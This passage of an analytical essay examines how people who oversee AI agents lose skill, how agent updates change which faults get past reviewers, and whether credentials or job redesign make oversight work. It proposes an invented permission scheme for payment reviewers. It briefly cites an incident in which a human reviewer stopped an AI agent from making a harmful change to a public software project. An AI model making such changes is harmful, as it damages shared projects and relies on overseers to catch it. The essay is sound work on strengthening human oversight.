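Some evidence for lasting harm is weaker than it sounds. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial findings that people who write essays with a language model have reduced brain connectivity, but brain activity during a task is a poor substitute for a later test of whether someone can still do the work.

### People who never learn the work

An accountant who entered invoices for ten years before using an agent may lose some of that skill, but a new employee who has only approved the agent's proposals has no earlier skill to refresh. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users like the new employee may never develop the knowledge to take over when automation fails, and that eventually nobody in an organisation may understand the work well enough to oversee it.

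This prediction would take many years to test, but the payment company would notice one consequence early. Someone has to invent realistic faults for the reviewers' tests and decide what the right answers are. If everyone who can do that retires, the company may keep using an old test that no longer covers the ways its agent fails.

New reviewers needn't learn every part of the old job, such as typing invoices quickly, but they do need to know how an honest supplier changes its bank details and why two similar invoices might both be genuine. Old cases with known outcomes could teach this faster than the original job did, because trainees would immediately find out which frauds they missed. The company would still have to pay for training in work that its agent normally does, and it may be tempted to stop paying once the experienced staff seem able to cope.

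### Testing the proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues' summary of their argument, "oversight degrades the overseer", may be too broad. Much of their evidence concerns people who use AI to do their own work, and oversight can include plenty of practice if the employer plants faults and gives feedback. An overseer who mostly clicks "approve" is at much greater risk of losing skill.

They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and the Berlin students adapted after a single failure. People seem most likely to adapt when they find out about their mistakes, which is also when employers least need other remedies.

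Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of measures for developers and employers. The evidence supports some of them much better than others.

| Proposal | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors in the agent's output | Experiencing failures reduced errors in small experiments, though only for the kind of failure experienced | Use it, with varied faults |
| Enforce breaks and share long tasks | Interruptions restored attention in laboratory studies | Use it, and test the timing on the job |
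| Ask for fewer approvals, or group related actions | Plausible if the remaining requests include most of the danger | Use it where missed actions are reversible |
| Have reviewers do the work without AI | Skills plausibly fade without practice, but it is unclear how much practice preserves them | Use it and measure the effect |
| Train people to notice when their attention is slipping | Urging people to be attentive had no effect, and some students looked without taking anything in | Don't rely on it |
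| Have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's | It stops the agent's answer from influencing their first judgement, but takes longer | Reserve it for high-stakes cases |

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the agent. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. A reviewer who knows that managers distrust fast approvals could leave each invoice open for a minute without checking it. Tests with planted faults are harder to game in this way, because the reviewer has to find the fault.

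### What renewal should require

Air traffic controllers stay in practice by doing their ordinary work, so European rules can count hours on the job as evidence of skill. Hours spent approving an agent's proposals are weaker evidence, because the agent does much of the work that the reviewer needs to practise. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, makes a similar point and compares overseers with pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot.

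The payment company could therefore ask each reviewer to check 40 old invoices a month without seeing the agent's recommendation. At five minutes each, this would take three hours and 20 minutes, or about 2% of a 160-hour month. Someone should mark the answers, since a reviewer who rushes through all 40 gains little. A reviewer whose score has fallen could work with a colleague until it recovers.

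Renewal should also include practice with the current agent's failures. The reviewer would see wrong recommendations, faults that the agent didn't flag, and unusual but sound payments, with feedback after each decision. The reviewer should do a new session whenever the agent is updated to a new version, even if the old permission is still valid for months.

A reviewer's permission should include limits on time and volume, because a reviewer can pass every test and still be unreliable in the fourth hour of a shift. The company might keep its limit of 30 proposals an hour and add a short break every half hour. If reviewers catch fewer planted faults late in the day, it should shorten their sessions or give them fewer payments to review.

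None of the evidence gives a precise renewal date, and the 90-day limit for air traffic controllers comes from a different job. The company could randomly assign some reviewers to practise monthly and others every three months, then compare how many planted faults they catch. If the two groups do equally well, it can choose the cheaper schedule.

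## Would credentials make AI agents safer?

A company that wants to certify the people who oversee its AI agents could borrow a system from hospitals, air traffic control or annotation companies. Each system certifies something different and leaves something important unchecked.

| | Hospital privileges (US) | Air traffic control (EU) | Annotator screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is certified | One doctor's permission to do particular procedures at one hospital | One controller's competence in particular sectors or positions at one unit | One person's suitability for a project |
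| Who decides | The hospital's governing body, on its doctors' advice | A public authority, relying on an assessor at the unit | The developer or its contractor |
| How skill is tested | Records of training and past cases, then a review of the first cases | Written and oral exams, simulators and observation in live traffic | Agreement with researchers or other annotators, and golden questions |
| What ends the permission | A bad review, or failure to renew | 90 days without use, a failed assessment, or expiry after three years at most | The end of the project, low scores or suspected cheating |
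| What goes unchecked | Often, how well a specialist does the specialist part of the job | Rare emergencies that no simulator includes | Mistakes that most annotators share |

The controllers' system gives the best evidence of skill but is too slow for a company that often replaces its agent. Annotation companies test people quickly, but their tests are often short and easy. A company could combine the useful parts of these approaches by giving a reviewer permission for one task, as hospitals do, and planting test items in the reviewer's work on the actual system.

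The argument that this would make agents safer has four premises:

1. A person can recognise the faults that matter.
2. Someone who shows this skill in a test keeps it at work, even after the agent changes.
3. Choosing better people improves safety more than changing the interface, the workload or the agent's permissions.
4. The gains exceed the costs.

### Recognising the faults of a better expert

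AI systems now outperform licensed professionals at some of the work that an employer might ask those professionals to oversee. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors, questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis.

According to the Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches got 36% right, and those without such help got 22%. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

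The doctors were generalists. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) points out that specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases, and that none took part. The cases were also simulated, so the results don't show how patients would have fared. Neither limitation would reassure a hospital that planned to have a general practitioner approve the system's diagnoses.

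Suppose a doctor with reference books reaches their own diagnosis and overrules the system whenever the two differ. If the doctor and the system make mistakes independently and never give the same wrong answer, the Microsoft figures imply the following for every 100 difficult cases:

- In 30 cases, both are right and there is nothing to overrule.
- In 53 cases, the system is right and the doctor is wrong.
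- In 6 cases, the doctor is right and the system is wrong.
- In 11 cases, both are wrong in different ways.

The doctor would therefore be right in only 6 of 70 disagreements, or about 9%. Overruling the system each time would correct 6 diagnoses and introduce 53 errors.

But checking a suggestion can be much easier than coming up with it, so an overseer doesn't have to compete with the system. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers a study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, partly on the records of actual emergency patients. In one case, the model suggested that a history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, might explain a patient's condition. A doctor who would never have thought of lupus could still look for it in the records and order a test.

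Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. Governments adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than government staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. Many of Green's examples concern future events, such as whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years, and a judge can't order a test to check such a prediction.

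The disagreement seems to depend on what evidence the overseer can get. A payment reviewer who can phone suppliers doesn't need to be better than the agent at reading invoices. A judge who has only a risk score and a personal impression of the defendant is in a much worse position, and a certificate wouldn't change that.

A program can also do some of the checking, such as comparing each invoice with every earlier one and blocking exact duplicates. But the reviewer's job then gets harder. If the program catches 40 of the 50 faults in 10,000 payments, the remaining 10 are probably the most difficult, and only about one payment in 1,000 is still faulty. People tend to miss more faults when faults are rare. The reviewer's exam should therefore use faults that the program misses, since a high score on exact duplicates would no longer show much about how well they do the job.

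### Whether skill survives an update

People who do well on tests with planted items also tend to do somewhat better at work, at least in airports and breast screening. Nobody seems to have shown this for people who oversee AI agents. It is reasonable to assume the same holds for them with one version of an agent if the planted faults resemble the real ones, but much less reasonable when the agent changes.

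Suppose a company's payment reviewer is very good at spotting duplicates and misread amounts but catches only half of the fraudulent bank details. The company then replaces its AI agent with one that makes far fewer clerical mistakes but is easier for fraudsters to fool. The table shows invented figures for 10,000 payments with each agent.

| Kind of fault | Share the reviewer catches | Old agent: faults | Old agent: missed | New agent: faults | New agent: missed |
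|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate invoice | 95% | 30 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Misread amount | 90% | 15 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Fraudulent bank details | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | | 50 | 5.5 | 20 | 5.75 |

The new agent makes 60% fewer faults, but slightly more faults get past the reviewer. The reviewer now catches 71% of faults overall, down from 89%, although their skill at catching each kind hasn't changed. Losses may also rise, because missed frauds tend to cost more than missed duplicates.

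A reviewer may not know that the agent has changed. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO with models from several companies, and Сизов reports that much of the improvement in accuracy came from stronger underlying models. A hospital could replace the model inside such a system without changing what the doctor sees on the screen.

In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members of a consortium on AI in finance recommended testing both the whole system and its parts, because firms or their suppliers can update a model independently. The parts also include prompts and the information the system retrieves. A permission that named only "version 4 of the payment agent" could therefore fail to reflect a change that matters to the reviewer.

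Full requalification after every small change would be wasteful. Before switching, the company could run the new agent on several thousand old invoices with known outcomes and compare its faults with those of the old agent. If the faults were similar, a short practice session would probably be enough. If a new kind of fault appeared or an old one became more common, reviewers should take a test on it. If the agent gained a new power, such as changing suppliers' records, the company should treat overseeing it as a new job and require a new permission.

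A trial on old invoices can't show how fraudsters will adapt to the new agent. The company would still need a supervised period with low payment limits, even for experienced reviewers.

Very frequent updates would defeat this approach, because a four-week test is of little use for a version that lasts two weeks. The company would have to keep each version for longer, or at least ask its supplier for notice of changes. If it could do neither, it would do better to certify general checking skills and admit that this is weaker evidence.

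### Choosing people or changing the job

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require.

Some of the evidence comes from real work. Police in London who used live facial recognition trusted it too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but tended to do so in harmful ways. When they overrode the algorithm, it was typically to detain someone it had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

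This is a serious objection to policies that add a human overseer and assume that solves the problem, but it is weaker against a system that tests overseers first. The studies mostly report how people did on average, and some of the police officers may have been much better than others at rejecting false matches. The survey also predates today's AI agents, whose work often leaves evidence that an overseer can check.

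Green would have public agencies justify an algorithm before they use it, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification. Tests with planted faults could supply some of the evidence about oversight. If an agency's best reviewers caught only 60% of an algorithm's dangerous mistakes, the agency would have a good reason not to use the algorithm for that decision.

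Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that financial regulators also doubt the value of having a person check each output. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, warned that such checks are an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process. The month after Alexander's article, the FSB sought comments on 12 proposed practices for senior managers (Investment Week, *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions*, 2026).

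Many firms have similar doubts. The Bank of England (2026) held three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, where participants said that AI agents challenge the idea of keeping a human in the loop. Several wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. In June 2026, members of the Bank's consortium said that human review may not be practical everywhere and suggested "wargaming", or simulating things going wrong. These were participants' opinions, and firms save money if they need fewer reviewers.

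Amazon has the same conflict of interest. It sells tools for running agents and would benefit if customers stopped reviewing each action by hand, as Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*. Hembree relays an interview with Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon. Brandwine says that people who approve agents' actions over and over soon do the job poorly. He could still be right about this despite Amazon's conflict of interest. Amazon's alternative is to limit each agent's permissions, add automatic guardrails and keep records that link every action to a responsible person.

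A rough calculation for the payment company suggests why changing the job can matter more than choosing who does it. Suppose 50 of 10,000 payments are faulty.

| What the company does | Faults that reach the reviewer | Share the reviewer catches | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 70% | 15 |
| Hires with a modestly useful test | 50 | 74% | 13 |
| Adds a program that blocks 20 duplicates | 30 | 70% | 9 |
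| Does both | 30 | 74% | 8 |

In this example, the program prevents six misses and the hiring test prevents two. These figures probably overstate the program's benefit, because they assume that the reviewer stays just as alert when faults become rarer and is equally good at catching every kind of fault. But the program works at any hour and will keep working after the best reviewer leaves.

Limiting an agent's permissions can also reduce the damage from faults that nobody catches. If the agent can't pay a new bank account until someone has phoned the supplier on a number already on file, many frauds will fail even when the reviewer approves them. If it can't send more than €50,000 without a second approval, the worst single loss is smaller.

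People matter more where nobody can write such a rule. An agent that answers customers' complaints might make a promise the company can't keep, in words that no filter recognises. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how a human reviewer stopped an AI agent from making a harmful change to a public software project. This case shows why a company might want a careful person as well as technical limits, but it doesn't show how often reviewers catch such changes or that a credential would make them catch more.

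No experiment seems to have directly compared choosing reviewers with redesigning their work. A company could run one by randomly assigning 40 reviewers to the old screen or a new one and planting the same faults for both groups. If the average share of faults caught differed by 15 points between the screens, but the best and worst reviewers on each screen differed by only 5, the company should spend its money on the screen. Each reviewer would need to see enough planted faults for the company to tell skill from luck.

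The premise that choosing people matters more than improving the job is probably false as a general claim. There can still be a case for credentials, because a company can improve the job first and then choose people for the job that remains. The order matters because a test on the old screen may select people for skills that the new screen makes unnecessary.

### What licensing costs and what it improves

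Compulsory credentials can be expensive for the public. A licence keeps out some incompetent people, but it also keeps out some competent ones who can't afford the training or spare the time. With fewer competitors, licence holders can charge more.

The White House's *Occupational Licensing* (2015) reviewed the evidence from the United States. Stricter licensing came with significantly higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, but with better quality in only 2 of 12. Quality is hard to measure, so the studies may have missed some benefits.

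Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, are one of the clearer cases. American states differ in how much they may do without a doctor. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), Kleiner, Marier and colleagues found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine child health check by 3% to 16%. They found no sign that the rules affected infant deaths or the cost of malpractice insurance.

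Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about home repairs in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020). Stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices on an online platform, but not with better customer ratings. Ratings are an imperfect measure of quality, because a customer may give a high rating to an electrician whose wiring causes a fire years later. Ratings of people who oversee AI agents would have the same problem, because the errors they fail to catch can stay hidden for a long time.

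Licensing has sometimes saved lives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) examines American midwives between 1900 and 1940 and estimates that licensing requirements reduced maternal deaths by 6% to 7%. Many midwives had little formal training, and basic hygiene could prevent fatal infections, so even a simple requirement could do a lot of good.

A national licence for AI overseers would be a gamble at present, because nobody has identified knowledge that reduces missed faults as clearly as hygiene reduced infections in childbirth. A licence might require a degree or a long course, and people who had paid for that training would have a reason to defend the requirement even if it proved useless. Small firms would probably struggle most to find licensed staff.

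An employer's own permission is much less restrictive. A person who fails the payment company's test can still apply elsewhere, and the company can drop a requirement that doesn't predict anything. But the company may lower its standard when it is short of reviewers. An outside examiner could mark the test, or at least inspect a sample of results, without the state having to decide who may enter the occupation.

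Suppose the company spends 33 hours writing 100 realistic faulty invoices, a senior colleague spends 4 hours rechecking a new reviewer's first 50 decisions, and the reviewer spends 40 hours a year practising. At €40 an hour, this costs about €3,100 for one reviewer in the first year. A full-time reviewer sees roughly 240 real faults a year. If each missed fault costs €2,000, the scheme pays for itself when the reviewer catches two more faults that year, which would raise the hit rate by less than one percentage point.

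If a missed fault costs only €50, the scheme would have to prevent 62 misses a year, or about a quarter of all the faults. Credentials therefore make sense mainly for large payments and other work where a missed fault is expensive.

### The overseer who takes the blame

A credential can also harm its holder. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to a failing machine takes the blame, which protects the machine's reputation and the people who designed or managed it.

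One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a misleading reading led operators to think there was too much, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Early headlines blamed human error.

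The operators made the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. But managers had known for weeks about problems with a pipe that helped start the accident, and designers had left the operators without the information they needed. A better-qualified operator might have guessed what was happening, but a water-level gauge would have been more dependable.

The concept also applies to automated cars. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had chosen to have one person watch a car that drove itself almost all the time, a job in which attention is likely to wander.

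Green describes a case in Detroit where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective's poor work deserved criticism, but people with more power had decided to use such an unreliable system.

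A certificate could make this problem worse. After a costly fraud, the payment company could defend itself by showing that its reviewer had passed the test, accepted responsibility and approved the transfer. A more impressive certificate would make this defence sound more convincing. The company might not mention that the reviewer had been handling 80 proposals an hour.

A well-written permission could instead protect the reviewer by stating what the company must provide. If it sets a limit of 30 proposals an hour and the company assigns more, the reviewer can show that the company broke the limit. A named manager should sign for the workload, the screen and the stop button. If the manager won't sign, the reviewer learns before taking the job that the company may not provide these conditions.

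### A permission for the payment reviewer

The following permission is invented, and the company would have to adjust its figures to its own losses and test results.

| Term | What the permission says |
|---|---|
| Scope | The reviewer may approve or stop supplier payments of up to €50,000 proposed by one version of the agent. They review no more than 30 proposals an hour, with a short break every half hour, and can see past invoices and phone suppliers. |
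| Test | Over four weeks of ordinary work, the company plants 50 faults that its automatic checks don't catch. Half are fraudulent bank details. The reviewer must catch at least 45 faults, including 23 of the 25 frauds, and wrongly stop no more than 2% of sound payments. Software blocks any planted payment that the reviewer approves. |
| Supervised start | During these four weeks, the reviewer may approve payments of up to €5,000 only. A senior colleague rechecks the first 50 decisions before any money leaves. |
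| Expiry | The permission ends after 12 months, or after 60 days without use. A change to the agent's model, instructions or powers suspends it until the reviewer completes the practice or test that the change requires. |
| Right to stop the agent | The reviewer may stop one payment or the whole agent without asking a manager. The money stays in the account until someone outside the purchasing department has looked into the reason. The company may not punish a stop made in good faith, or cut the reviewer's pay for stepping back when too tired to continue. |

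A reviewer who passes has shown, with 95% confidence, that they catch at least 80% of faults like the planted ones. Such a reviewer could still miss an expensive fault, so the company should keep the phone check on new bank details even for its best reviewers.

The examiner signs for the test result, and the finance director signs for everything the company has to provide. If the director later raises the limit on proposals, the director is responsible for any fault the reviewer misses because they had to hurry. That responsibility lasts until the reviewer passes a test at the new speed.
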